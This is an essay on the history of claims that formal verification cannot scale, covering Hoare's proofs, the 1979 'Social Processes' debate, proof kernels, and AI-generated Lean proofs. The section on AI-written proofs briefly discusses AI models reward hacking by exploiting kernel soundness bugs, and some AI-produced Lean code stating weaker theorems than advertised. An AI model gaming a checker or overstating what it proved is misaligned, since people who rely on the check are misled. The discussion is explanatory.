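# Predictions that formal verification could never scale, and what became of them

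## What formal verification is, and what "it cannot scale" can mean

Formal verification is the practice of showing, by mathematical proof or exhaustive analysis, that a computer system meets a specification. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. For example, a sorting routine must return the same items in ascending order, and a railway controller must never send two trains onto the same stretch of track. Verification aims to cover every possible input, while testing checks the results only for inputs someone chose to try.

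Researchers have worked on formal verification for almost as long as electronic computers have existed. For most of that time, other computer scientists have objected that it works only on toy examples, or that it "does not scale". People now raise the same objection to verifying artificial intelligence. But "does not scale" covers several quite different claims, and evidence that settles one may not settle the others.

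### Proving one short loop

Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces the method to a talk Alan Turing gave in Cambridge in June 1949. Turing compared a program to a long addition. If the total of each column is written down, a checker can check the columns separately and in any order. In a program, the column totals correspond to assertions, which are statements about the values in memory that should hold whenever the machine reaches a given point. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, made this a general method for flowcharts. He credited the underlying ideas to Saul Gorn and Alan Perlis, and Perlis later became one of the best-known critics of program proof. In 1969 Tony Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, extended the method from flowcharts to ordinary program text.

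Hoare's example divides one whole number by another using nothing but subtraction. Given x and y, it should find the quotient q and the remainder r:

```
r := x
q := 0
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y
    q := 1 + q
```

The sign := means "becomes". The program starts with r equal to x and keeps taking y away, counting the subtractions in q, until what is left is smaller than y. The specification is that when the program ends, x = r + y·q and r is less than y. With x = 17 and y = 5 the values run like this:

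| | r | q | r + 5·q |
|---|---|---|---|
| before the loop | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| after pass 1 | 12 | 1 | 17 |
| after pass 2 | 7 | 2 | 17 |
| after pass 3 | 2 | 3 | 17 |

The last column never changes. An assertion that is true before a loop starts and still true after every pass is a loop invariant, and here the invariant is x = r + y·q. It takes three steps to prove the program right for every x and y, and not only for 17 and 5:

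1. Before the loop, r is x and q is 0, so r + y·q equals x.
2. Suppose the invariant holds when a pass begins. The pass replaces r by r − y and q by 1 + q. The new sum is (r − y) + y·(1 + q), which comes to r + y·q again, and that was x.
3. The loop ends only when the test y ≤ r fails, so at the end r is less than y. The invariant still holds, and the two facts together are the specification.

Hoare wrote the same argument in twelve lines, each a small fact of arithmetic or an application of a fixed rule. His rule for assignments works backwards. If a statement is to be true after "q := 1 + q", then the same statement with 1 + q in place of q must be true before it. Starting with the invariant at the bottom of the loop and working up through the two assignments gives x = (r − y) + y·(1 + q), which simplifies to the invariant. Every step is substitution or bookkeeping, so a computer can check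 it. A proof written out so fully that a program can check every step is called a formal proof. Finding the invariant takes some thought, but the rest is drudgery, and Hoare called even this short proof "excessively tedious".

The specification also allows y to be 0, in which case the loop subtracts nothing and runs forever. The proof is still valid because it covers only what is true if the program ends, and Hoare pointed out that his rules gave no basis for proving that it does. *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) fixes this by requiring y to be greater than 0 at the start. Then r shrinks by at least one on every pass and can never drop below zero, so the loop must end. Turing had used the same method in 1949, with a single number that decreases at every step of his routine. Someone told only that the original version had been "proved" would not have known that the program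 could hang.

### What researchers had verified by the late 1970s

They had mostly verified short algorithms by hand. The examples that Apt and Olderog describe include Hoare's 1971 proof of FIND, a routine that rearranges an array until a chosen position holds the item that would be there if the whole array were sorted; Foley and Hoare's proof, the same year, of the sorting program Quicksort; and Hoare's 1972 proof of a program for the sieve of Eratosthenes, the ancient procedure for listing prime numbers. These programs are short but not easy. FIND has loops nested three deep, and its proof is intricate. That proof was not formal in the strict sense, because Hoare wrote it in mathematical prose that a patient reader could have expanded into rule-by-rule steps. He also dealt only informally with whether the program stops.

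In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the most famous attack on the field, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis wrote that the largest tasks within reach were algorithms like FIND and model programs like GCD, which computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. This assessment came from their summary of the verifiers' own case, and they said they did not dispute it. They added that nobody had yet verified a working system. Hoare had also been cautious from the start. He wrote in 1969 that proofs of nontrivial programs would not become widespread until "considerably more powerful proof techniques" existed, and that even then the work would not be easy.

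So both camps agreed on the facts of the 1970s and disagreed about where things would go from there.

### What no method can do

One objection to verification rests on a theorem, so it does not depend on the state of the art. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine correctly, for every program and input, whether the program will stop or run for ever on that input. If such a program, H, existed, one could write another program, D, that reads the text of any program p and uses H to find out whether p stops when given its own text as input. D then loops for ever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs for ever". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H outputs, so H is wrong about D and no such H can exist.

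In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks, that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem states that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. Being a correct division program is one example. Putting any program p in front of the division loop makes a combined program that runs p and then divides. The combined program divides correctly exactly when p stops. A perfect checker of division programs would therefore solve the halting problem, so none can exist.

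The theorems establish that for *every* method there is *some* program it cannot decide. It is easy to conclude from this that "proving programs correct is impossible", but that confuses the order of "every" and "some". The theorems don't show that any particular program is beyond proof. The division loop belongs to the class of all programs, which no method can decide, yet its proof takes three steps.

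Compare a loop of about the same length:

```
while n > 1 do
    if n is even then n := n / 2
    else n := 3·n + 1
```

Starting from 27, the Collatz loop takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232 before it comes down to 1. The Collatz conjecture says that the loop stops for every starting number, but nobody knows whether that is true. In a post on the mathematics forum Mathstodon on 1 December, theHigherGeometer (2026) suggested it as perhaps the hardest open conjecture that is simple to explain. The length of a program is evidently a poor guide to the difficulty of proving something about it. Mathematicians have not found a proof about the Collatz loop, but the halting theorem does not show that one is impossible.

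The theorem does limit proofs, because for any sound set of axioms and rules, some program runs forever although no proof of this follows from them. (If there were always a proof, a computer could solve the halting problem by running any given program while searching through all proofs.) How often working programmers encounter such a program is an empirical question. In 1967 Floyd wrote, "Most correct programs, however, can be proved to terminate." This is plausible, because people who write a loop normally have a reason to expect it to stop, usually a simple one such as a counter that runs down.

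A tool can look for simple reasons and return "unknown" when it finds none. This contradicts neither theorem, because the tool does not promise an answer every time. In the mid-2000s, Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko described one in *Termination Proofs for Systems Code* that could handle program fragments of more than 20,000 lines, with nested loops and pointers. They tried it on device drivers, the programs through which an operating system controls hardware.

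Both theorems also assume a machine with unlimited memory. A real computer has only finitely many states, so in principle one could settle any question about it by checking them all. The standard objection to model checking, the automatic search of every state a system can reach, is that there are too many states. This objection is about the time and memory required rather than what is logically possible.

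### Four things that can fail to scale

Someone who doubts that verification scales may be thinking of system size, since a method that works on thirty lines may fail on a hundred thousand. Or they may be worried about the work needed per line. One rough measure of this is the proof-to-code ratio, the lines of proof divided by the lines of program verified. Suppose a thousand-line program needs five lines of proof for each line of code. If the ratio stays the same, a million-line program needs five million lines of proof, which is a lot of work but of a familiar kind. If the ratio doubles with every tenfold growth in size, the same program needs forty million. A single large project, verified at great expense, could refute the claim that large systems are impossible to verify while supporting the claim that verifying them is ruinously expensive.

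Formal verification can also prove properties of different strengths. A proof may show that a program always stops, that it never reads memory it should not touch, or that it does exactly what a full specification requires. These proofs differ enormously in how useful they are and how much work they take.

Scale can also mean share, the fraction of all the software in use that anyone has verified. Share depends on money and habit as much as on technique. In *Retrospective*, a look back at his own paper after forty years, Hoare (2009) expected that engineers would always reach a point where writing an accurate specification costs more than it is worth and testing is adequate and cheaper. If he is right, much software would remain unverified even with excellent tools.

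The termination tool made good progress on size and effort but hardly any on the strength of what it proves. It went from textbook loops to fragments of 20,000 lines, and the analysis is automatic, so nobody writes the proof by hand. But the tool would pass a driver that always stops, even if it writes the wrong data to the disk. FIND is the opposite case, with a proof that the routine stops and gives the right result, but for a program that fits on a page. So one person can correctly cite the termination tool as proof that verification scales, and another can correctly reply that nobody has verified what those drivers actually do.

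### How to judge a prediction that something is impossible

Judging whether such a prediction came true requires establishing exactly what its author said could not be done, and by what method, then checking whether anyone later did it.

De Millo and colleagues wrote of "the basic impossibility of verifying any system large enough and flexible enough" for real-world work. This claim about size covers every such system, so one clear counterexample would refute it. They also reported that some verifiers conceded the method to be unworkable for the vast majority of programs. Refuting that would require a count of programs rather than a single success. Finally, they imagined a programmer feeding a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and getting back a 20,000-line verification. They invented this proof-to-code ratio of about 67 for the sake of argument, but it can be compared with the ratios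 of real projects.

The method matters because critics often have a particular one in mind. If they predict that no one will ever prove a large program correct by hand, a proof that a computer found and checked does not refute the prediction, though it may make it unimportant.

A prediction is refuted if someone did what its author said nobody could do, in the sense of scale the author meant and by a method the prediction covered. It is borne out if people made a serious attempt and the thing remains undone, or if they did it only with the effort or within the limits the critic predicted. "Borne out" is always provisional for a prediction containing the word "never", since a later success would overturn it. A prediction is not tested if it is worded so loosely that no event could count against it, or if nobody has seriously tried to do what it says is impossible. In the second case, the absence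 of a verified system is not yet evidence that the critic was right.

The same three verdicts apply separately to each premise of an argument. For example, a critic can be right that large proofs are unreadable but wrong that unreadable proofs are worthless.

Hoare checked a forecast of his own in *Retrospective*. He recalled that when he left industry for a university post in 1968, he expected that his line of research would not find widespread practical use in industry until after he retired. He retired in 1999 and judged the expectation "entirely fulfilled". The forecast is a good one to check because it has a date and uses a specific sense of scale, share. However, "widespread" has no number attached, Hoare is judging his own forecast, and the retirement date comes from memory. In 1969 he wrote only that wide use would have to wait for better proof techniques, and he gave no year. It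 is still fair to say the forecast was borne out. Most predictions against verification are harder to score because they seldom include a date and often shift between size, cost and share within a single page.

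## The argument that nobody would believe a program proof

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis raised several objections to program proofs, mostly about size, cost and the difficulty of writing down what a program is for. Their central objection, however, was that even a complete and correct formal proof for a large working system would be worthless, because nobody would have a good reason to believe it.

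### How the paper came about

The argument grew out of discussions at a US Defense Department conference in Durham, North Carolina, in July 1976. De Millo and colleagues presented a first version at a programming languages symposium in Los Angeles in January 1977. In April they submitted it to the journal *Communications of the ACM*, which published a heavily rewritten version in May 1979.

Perlis had won the first Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. De Millo and Lipton did not yet have tenure, and Bill Gasarch (2021), in *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper*, credits them with courage for publishing the paper. Lipton (2021), in *Thursday—June 17th—A Debate on Program Correctness*, recalled that he and his coauthors were responding to the then-common view that people should prove programs correct the same way they prove there are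 infinitely many primes. De Millo did most of the writing, with much help from Mary-Claire van Leunen, an expert on technical prose, which may be why the paper is much more quotable than its opponents' replies.

De Millo and Lipton were also working on other ways to gain confidence in programs. Lipton (2022) mentions two in *Discussion About Proving—Again*. One was random testing of programs that compute polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a program that gives the right answer at randomly chosen points is very unlikely to be wrong elsewhere. The other was mutation testing, in which a tester plants small errors in a program to see whether the tests catch them. So De Millo and Lipton cared about correctness, but they thought proof was the wrong way to get it.

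### How mathematicians come to believe a theorem

De Millo and colleagues began with mathematics because the verifiers had taken it as their model. They pointed out that a published proof settles very little. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem (that four colours are enough for any flat map) stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw in it. Stanislaw Ulam had estimated that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, and most of their colleagues ignore nearly all of them.

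A theorem that survives goes through a long social process. Its discoverer tells colleagues about it in the hallway or sketches it on a napkin and, if they find it plausible, circulates a draft. Referees read it and a journal prints it. Readers then put the proof in their own words. Gauss alone found at least half a dozen proofs of his law of quadratic reciprocity. Other mathematicians generalise the theorem, use it in further proofs and connect it with other fields. The 1977 version by De Millo and colleagues cites forcing as an example, which Paul Cohen introduced into set theory in 1964. Very few logicians believed Cohen's proofs at first. By 1976, after others had recast the idea in more familiar terms, graduate students learned it routinely, and half of a random selection of papers from the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* depended on it.

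People only go to this trouble for theorems that are simple and interesting, and the theorems in program proofs are neither. As an example, the authors printed a condition that someone had to prove about a program for the fast Fourier transform, a standard calculation in signal processing. The condition is full of subscripts and set definitions and takes up much of a column. They wrote that nobody would run into a friend's office with such a thing. Readers could therefore believe a verification only "blindly, as a pure act of faith, or not at all."

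The argument can be laid out in five steps:

1. Mathematicians believe theorems because people have read, retold, generalised and used the proofs.
2. Program proofs are long, shallow and dull, so nobody will read them.
3. No community will therefore form around them to do for program proofs what mathematicians do for theirs.
4. Without such a community, people have no good reason to believe a program proof.
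5. So program proofs cannot raise anyone's confidence in software.

The authors summed up their disagreement with the verifiers in two small tables that match mathematics to programming. Here they are side by side:

| Mathematics | The verifiers' analogy, according to the authors | The authors' own analogy |
|---|---|---|
| theorem | program | specification |
| proof | verification | program |
| imaginary formal demonstration | (no entry) | verification |

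The paper compares a program to an ordinary proof, which people write, read and pass around. It compares a verification to the complete formal derivation that mathematicians imagine behind a proof but almost never write down.

Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, doubt that anyone in the field would have been comfortable with the analogy in the middle column, for which the 1979 paper gives no source. They also point out that the authors' own analogy was close to one that was already driving research on computer-checked proof. This is the Curry–Howard correspondence, which William Howard had circulated in a draft in 1969. It matches a theorem to a type (a label for the kind of value a program produces) and a proof to a program of that type. In a rich enough system, the type can be a whole specification, such as "a list with the same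 items as the input, in ascending order". Checking the proof then amounts to type checking, which compilers do all the time. So the analogy that was meant to show why verification must fail describes quite well how several proof assistants work. (A proof assistant is software in which people or AI models write formal proofs and have them checked.)

### The reception

*Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, in the November 1979 Communications of the ACM, contains ten pages of replies. Many readers were delighted. Allan Pomerantz, a manager in business computing, called the original article the first he had enjoyed in the journal since joining the association in 1973, and said it explained why he need not wait for proofs of his company's programs. Richard Hill, who had worked on statistical software for ten years, could not recall a case in which a proof of correctness would have been useful.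 These letters are good evidence of what practitioners wanted but weaker evidence of what proofs could do, since hardly anyone had yet tried one on software like theirs.

Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist at SRI International, noticed that the May issue also contained the association's rules for publishing programs. The rules covered Fortran dialects and indentation but did not require any demonstration that a program was correct. Lamport proposed accepting the paper's argument and holding programmers to the ordinary human standard of mathematics, under which an author must convince colleagues with an argument, not just test cases. In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor* in Communications of the ACM, he granted that the paper made "some excellent observations". But he complained that it compared a reasonable engineering approach without verification to a version of verification that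 only its most naive supporters held, though he admitted there were quite a few of them.

Edsger Dijkstra, one of the founders of the field, had already answered the 1977 version in *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*. He objected that "we all know of cases" in which a proof had dramatically increased confidence in a piece of software. According to John Regehr, who quotes their reply on his blog, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis refused to concede that this had ever happened with real software. Neither side had measurements. In their response to the November letters, the three complained, fairly at the time, that there was no objective evidence that verification worked as well as even ad hoc testing, only testimonials from verifiers.

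The paper seems to have hurt the field, though it is hard to say how much. In a January 2010 editorial, *More Debate, Please!*, Vardi wrote that it had convinced many computer scientists that formal verification was a futile area of research. In hindsight, he judged the paper "rather misguided". Gasarch reports from a 2021 event with De Millo and Lipton that after the paper, funding for verification fell and students were steered away from the field. The speakers were the paper's authors and a moderator who agreed with them, and the report contains no figures. In the comments, a computer science professor who had written a 120-page survey of verification said that many people had lost their jobs because of the paper. Gasarch replied that it may have been a self-fulfilling prophecy.

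The fullest history is *Mechanizing Proof* (2001) by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, which De Millo and Lipton recommend. According to a review in American Scientist, MacKenzie is not dogmatic about whether proof is formal deduction or a social process, and lets both sides state their case. The review in Times Higher Education, *Tale of leaky data, bugs and spooks*, mentions the 1979 attack but says formally verified systems fell out of favour because they were late and expensive. Cost and the 1979 paper could both have put funders off, and nobody has separated the two effects. If the paper did drive away money and students, some of the slow progress that followed was a result of its forecast and can't count as independent support for it.

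### Do mathematicians believe only what they have read?

The paper's account of mathematics in the 1970s is largely right, and its critics mostly accepted it, but they denied that it explains what makes a proof correct. Lamport wrote that a theorem either follows from a set of axioms or does not, and he did not want the matter "decided by a general election". W. D. Maurer, a verification researcher at George Washington University whose letter was by far the longest, thought that mathematicians' many errors showed only that they should check their proofs by computer.

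One of the paper's own stories supports its critics better than its authors. An American and a Japanese group had published contradictory results about the same object in topology. De Millo and colleagues recount that the groups exchanged proofs, and that each had every incentive to find the other's mistake, but neither could. A third group then repeated the work and got the American answer, and the Japanese group withdrew to reconsider. An independent repetition of the calculation changed opinion after careful reading by motivated experts had failed.

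Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture was a harder test. The conjecture says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the usual way of stacking oranges, and Hales's proof depends on a large amount of computation. According to Asperti and colleagues, referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* spent three years on the proof and concluded that they believed it but could not check it thoroughly. The journal published a short version and posted the computer code on its website without review. Hales then started the Flyspeck project to produce a formal proof, which he and his collaborators finished in 2014. The full social process at the best journal in the subject had not produced certainty, and Hales himself used a machine to complete the check.

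This example did not change Lipton's mind. In *A Polemical Overreach?* (2019), he admitted mixed feelings about the 1979 paper but defended its main idea, that a proof must explain why something is true. He compared Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture with Maryna Viazovska's proof of the corresponding theorem for spheres in eight dimensions. Several people understood Viazovska's proof within days, and within a week it had led to a solution in twenty-four dimensions, whereas Hales's proof was not understood so quickly and did not lead to a similar advance.

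That difference is real, but it concerns what a proof is good for besides belief. The science journalist Dana Mackenzie, whom Asperti and colleagues quote, suggested in 2005 that computers might separate certifying that a statement is true from explaining why, two jobs that proofs had done together since Euclid. A mathematician usually wants both, but the owner of a braking system needs the certificate and can do without a deep understanding of why the brakes work. The premise that mathematicians come to believe theorems through a social process has therefore held up, but the stronger claim that they can come to believe them in no other way has been refuted.

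### Are program proofs unreadable?

Maurer disputed the claim that nobody gets excited about a verification. A colleague of his could not show that a short sorting program always stops. The program uses a marker I to track its position in a list of 100 numbers, and compares the number at that position with the next. If the two are in order, I goes up by one. If not, the program swaps them and I goes down by one, unless it is already at the start, in which case it goes up by one. The program stops when I reaches 100. Because I can go down as well as up, it can't serve as the steadily shrinking number needed to prove termination.

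Maurer had left and was about a mile down the interstate when he saw the answer, and he rushed back to his colleague's office with it. Let U be the number of all pairs in the list, adjacent or not, that are in the wrong order. Every swap lowers U by one. Now consider 2U − I + 99:

| What the program does | Change in U | Change in I | Change in 2U − I + 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no swap, moves forward | 0 | +1 | −1 |
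| swap at the start, moves forward | −1 | +1 | −3 |
| swap elsewhere, moves back | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The quantity is a whole number that falls on every pass and never drops below zero, so the program must stop.

The authors replied that Maurer's argument made their point for them. He could mull the program over on the highway because it was eleven lines long, clean and interesting. They asked whether he would do the same for the report-writing code in a Cobol package for fixed assets, since they had seen such code and found it "detailed and baroque and valuable" but very boring. They accused both Maurer and Lamport of confusing algorithms, which people discuss, with programs, which they do not.

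The authors were right about this. Maurer had conceded that a reader can't really read the *formal* version of a verification, adding only that the same is true of any totally formal proof in mathematics. Dijkstra was more hopeful, and thought that a nice formal treatment was the most concise and convincing way to communicate an argument, and that a good mathematician finds theorems with short proofs. This is true of the programs he liked to write about. But Asperti and colleagues mention formal proofs of three well-known theorems, including the four-colour theorem, that run to between 30,000 and 75,000 lines each, and nobody reads such files from beginning to end to learn from them.

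The paper offered little evidence on this point. The University of Edinburgh's teaching note *Feedback on De Millo et al Paper* observes that the support for the claim consists of informal argument from experience and one short example. Still, the guess that full formal proofs of large programs would go unread has proved correct.

Asperti and colleagues argue that people can perhaps manage long formal proofs, since they already manage large programs. A large program, like a formal proof, is an extremely long text in a strictly formal language. Most of it is dull, and no one person has read all of it. Yet programs work most of the time, so people must have found ways to manage such texts without reading them through.

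### Trusting what nobody reads

Maurer's best reply was about compilers, the programs that translate what programmers write into instructions for the machine. People once did this translation by hand. When compilers arrived, many objected that the output was too long and that a machine was taking over a fascinating human job, but they eventually stopped caring. Maurer wrote that nobody reads a compiler's output; "one simply trusts the compiler and goes about one's business." He hoped people would one day trust verifiers in the same way.

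The comparison shows that people can reasonably rely on a long formal text that nobody has read. But programmers get evidence about a compiler every day, because a badly translated program tends to crash or give wrong answers. If a verifier wrongly accepts a proof, nothing visible happens until the program fails, perhaps years later, so trust in verifiers had to come from something else.

Harvey Abramson of the University of British Columbia raised the same difficulty in his letter. If a program that verifies programs is run on itself and prints "Verified", why should anyone believe it? If a second verifier has to check the first, what checks the second? The authors called the point technically correct but did not think it made verification meaningless.

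Researchers dealt with this regress by making the last part that has to be trusted very small. Robin Milner worked out the method in the 1970s in a system called LCF. In LCF, "theorem" is a special type of value, and the only operations that can create a value of this type are the basic rules of logic. One such rule takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". Users can write programs of any size and complexity to search for proofs. A search program with bugs may run forever or find nothing, but it cannot return a false theorem, because the programming language blocks any attempt to create a theorem without applying the rules. Paulson (2017) writes in *Computational Logic* that users' code "does not compromise correctness".

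The proof kernel is the part that applies or checks the rules. In HOL Light, the main system Hales used, it is a few hundred lines long. An expert can read it in an afternoon, and many have. The kernel belongs to the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it seems to mean, including the specification and any assumptions about the hardware. The other parts of the trusted base raise their own problems, but the length of a proof is no longer a problem, because the same short program checks every step, whether there are a hundred or ten million.

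With a proof-checking kernel, people can read, discuss and reuse that one kernel instead of every proof. Each proof the kernel checks is a further use of it. If belief grows through use and study, as "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" argues, a much-used and much-studied kernel ought to be very believable.

Some proof assistants also make it easy to check a proof independently. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) write out each finished proof as a complete object, which the kernel then checks from start to finish. Other people can write their own checker in a different programming language and run it on the same object. A false proof would pass both checkers only if they shared a mistake or each had one that the proof happened to trigger. The second checker plays the same role as the third group in the topology story, but this takes much less work because nobody has to find the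 proof again.

Kernels do have mistakes. In August 2026, Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, published a post-mortem on a soundness bug in the Lean kernel. This is the worst kind of defect in a proof checker because it can let through a proof of something false. Finding one does not make the theorems checked earlier false, and any doubt about them need not last long, since people can run the old proofs through a corrected kernel and through independent checkers. But it does refute the idea that a kernel can be trusted permanently because it is small. People have to keep examining it, as the social-process view would predict.

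There is also direct evidence of the kind De Millo, Lipton and Perlis asked for in 1979. A reader commenting on Lipton's 2019 post pointed to a test of C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random programs and looks for wrong translations. It found errors in every compiler its makers tried, including CompCert. But in the central part of CompCert, which its developers had proved correct in Coq, Csmith found no wrong translations after about six years of processor time. Very few people can have read that proof in full. This is one compiler and one kind of error, but a large independent test agreed with the unread proof and found errors in the compilers that had no proof. This refutes the claim that an unread proof can't raise confidence in real software.

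In 2010 De Millo and Lipton defended the paper in a letter, printed with Vardi's reply in *Communications of the ACM* under the title *Too Much Debate?*. They stood by its prediction that "human-written proofs of real systems" would not work for lack of a social process, and said that there were still none. Limited to proofs that people write and check by hand, the prediction has held up well. But this version leaves out proofs written or checked by machine, for which the prediction failed. The 1979 paper's summary covered formal verifications "no matter how obtained", and its text included an argument that even a working automatic verifier would not deserve belief.

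### The community that was not supposed to form

De Millo and colleagues wrote that a lone fanatic might verify a program but would never have a reason to read anyone else's verification. They predicted that "no community could develop." The prediction was unusually clear for this debate, and it was wrong.

The Archive of Formal Proofs, which opened in 2004, works like a journal for proofs in the proof assistant Isabelle. Authors submit entries, editors review them, and maintainers keep the accepted ones working as Isabelle changes. Its contents range from pure mathematics to verified algorithms. Mathlib, the main library for Lean, is a single shared body of mathematics, and experienced members review each contribution before accepting it. They argue about whether a definition is general enough, whether a lemma already exists in another form and what to call it. "Social Processes and Proofs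 of Theorems and Programs" lists much the same activities for ordinary mathematics: reading, refereeing, discussing, generalising, using and connecting.

The 1977 version of the paper came close to predicting this. It ends much more hopefully than the 1979 version, with "every reason to believe" that social mechanisms could make verification more like real mathematics. It suggests building libraries of general structures, so that confidence in the general case would carry over to each instance, and writing proofs at a higher level than programs so that people could reuse them elsewhere. The 1979 version keeps the library idea only as advice on how to write reliable software. The people who built the proof libraries did roughly what the 1977 version had recommended.

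The Fields medallist Peter Scholze asked Lean users to verify one of his most important theorems because he wanted to be surer of the proof. A commenter on Gasarch's post noted that Scholze had written about their progress less than two weeks before the 2021 event.

Libraries contain formal proofs about groups, graphs, sorting and memory because many people need the same facts. People have much less reason to share a proof about one company's billing system, the kind of program the authors had in mind. Their prediction that no community could develop was wrong as stated. A narrower prediction, that nobody outside the company would care about the proof of its billing system, remains untested because almost nobody has written such proofs.

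### Proofs that no person wrote

Until recently, a person who wrote a formal proof had usually spent months with the material, so they knew what the theorem was supposed to mean and would have noticed if the proof assistant had accepted something absurd. AI models now write formal proofs in huge quantities, and that informal safeguard is gone.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a prominent advocate of Lean, takes up the problem in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He wrote it in November, a month after OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Three of the papers, none with Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error. Some people conclude that the papers with code must be right. Others answer that Lean has already had one soundness bug and may have more, and that AI models "reward hack", meaning they look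 for ways to pass a check without doing what the check is for. Reward hacking makes a kernel bug more serious than it used to be, because a person proving a theorem in good faith is unlikely to stumble on an obscure flaw in the kernel, but a system trained to get its code accepted might find and use it.

Buzzard thinks the truth lies between these positions, and that a Lean proof gives strong evidence once somebody has asked certain questions about it. One question is whether the formal statement matches the theorem the paper claims. He gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. No one could prove it, so the mistake would soon come to light.

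A statement that is true but weaker than advertised is more dangerous, because the kernel accepts the proof. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 results, the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem, which a reader who saw only the words "checked in Lean" would not have known. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an open question in algebra since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. Buzzard considers that impressive in itself, and he adds that OpenAI never said the code covered every headline result.

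Another question is whether the code compiles, which in practice means whether someone other than its producer has run the check. This can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for anything until the company lent him a 96-core machine.

The classification of finite simple groups is the most striking case. These groups are the building blocks of all finite symmetries, and the theorem lists them all, in several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. About a hundred authors wrote the original proof, which Asperti and colleagues put at more than 10,000 pages across 500 journal articles. Mathematicians accepted it through the process that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described, although it is too long for most of them to have read.

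In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof. According to Buzzard, the file that states the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated Lean code. Nobody needs to read most of it, since the kernel checks the proofs. But around 5,600 lines contain the definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, and these determine what the theorem means. A kernel cannot check whether a definition describes the group that mathematicians mean. Buzzard writes that by far the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, since the statement would probably be false if an entry in the list of groups were wrong. He had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully.

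## The argument that small proofs do not add up to large ones

De Millo and colleagues thought the scaling-up argument, as they called it, was the verifiers' only "really fetching" defence. According to this argument, verifiers in the 1970s could handle only small algorithms but would learn to handle harder ones. Because large systems consist of small algorithms, verifying a large system would mean adding up many small verifications. People could read and discuss each of these, even though nobody could read the whole.

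The authors accepted the forecast about algorithms. They denied that it would help with software that sends bills or sells tickets, and they made four claims:

- Real systems are not built from tidy algorithms. Programmers fill them with patches and special cases. By one estimate, more than half the code consists of user interfaces and error messages, which the authors called unverifiable "by definition".
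- There is no reason to believe that a big verification can be the sum of many small ones.
- There is no reason to believe that a modified program is any easier to verify than the original was.
- A verification does not carry over to any other program, even one that differs by a single line.

All four rested on the idea that programs lack continuity. Changing one bit can wreck a program, while a large change sometimes has no visible effect. The paper compared arguing from small proofs to large ones with concluding, after an hour of babysitting, that one could raise ten children.

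Euclid was a programming language whose designers expected people to verify every program written in it. Harvey Abramson, who had asked who would verify the verifier, ended his letter to Communications of the ACM by saying he suspected that no major Euclid program would ever be verified "by man, woman, child, beast, or machine", whether it was a verifier, a compiler, a database management system or an operating system. Earlier in the letter he had said that any language with similar aims could be substituted for Euclid.

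### One main program, n subroutines, n + 1 proofs

Maurer answered that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis did not know how verifiers dealt with subroutines, the named pieces of a program that other pieces can call. Each subroutine has an entry assertion, which must be true when it starts, and an exit assertion, which is then true when it finishes. A program with a main part and n subroutines needs n + 1 proofs, one for each piece.

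Take Hoare's division loop and make it a subroutine called divide. Its entry assertion is that x is not negative and y is greater than 0. Its exit assertion is that x = r + y·q, with r at least 0 and less than y. A main program can use it to turn a number of seconds, s, into hours, minutes and seconds:

```
(a, sec) := divide(s, 60)
(h, min) := divide(a, 60)
```

The proof goes as follows:

1. Prove once, with the loop invariant, that divide meets its exit assertion whenever its entry assertion holds.
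2. Check the entry assertion at both calls. 60 is greater than 0, and neither s nor a is negative.
3. Read off the exit assertions. The first call gives s = sec + 60·a, and the second gives a = min + 60·h. Both sec and min are less than 60.
4. Substitute the second equation into the first, which gives s = sec + 60·min + 3600·h. This is what the main program was supposed to achieve.

Steps 2 to 4 don't depend on how divide works. There are two proofs, one for divide and one for the main program, and there would still be two if the main program called divide a thousand times. If someone replaces the slow loop with long division, they must prove that the new routine meets the same assertions, but the proof of the main program remains valid. A proof of a whole system built this way from separate proofs of its parts is called a compositional proof.

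Maurer used the same reasoning against the claim about modified programs. A careless one-bit change makes a correct program incorrect, so nobody can prove it correct. But when a programmer makes a correct change, every unchanged subroutine keeps its assertions and its proof. Maurer expected the change in the proof to be bigger than the change in the program, "but not that much bigger."

De Millo and his coauthors replied that Maurer had missed the point. They argued that there was no notion of continuity that made scaling up sensible, but they did not say what was wrong with his n + 1 proofs.

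### When two names refer to the same memory

Maurer said his method worked provided that a subroutine receives copies of the caller's values and hands copies back. In many languages, a subroutine can also receive the addresses of the caller's variables and work on those variables directly. Maurer admitted that proof techniques for this case were sometimes of "questionable validity".

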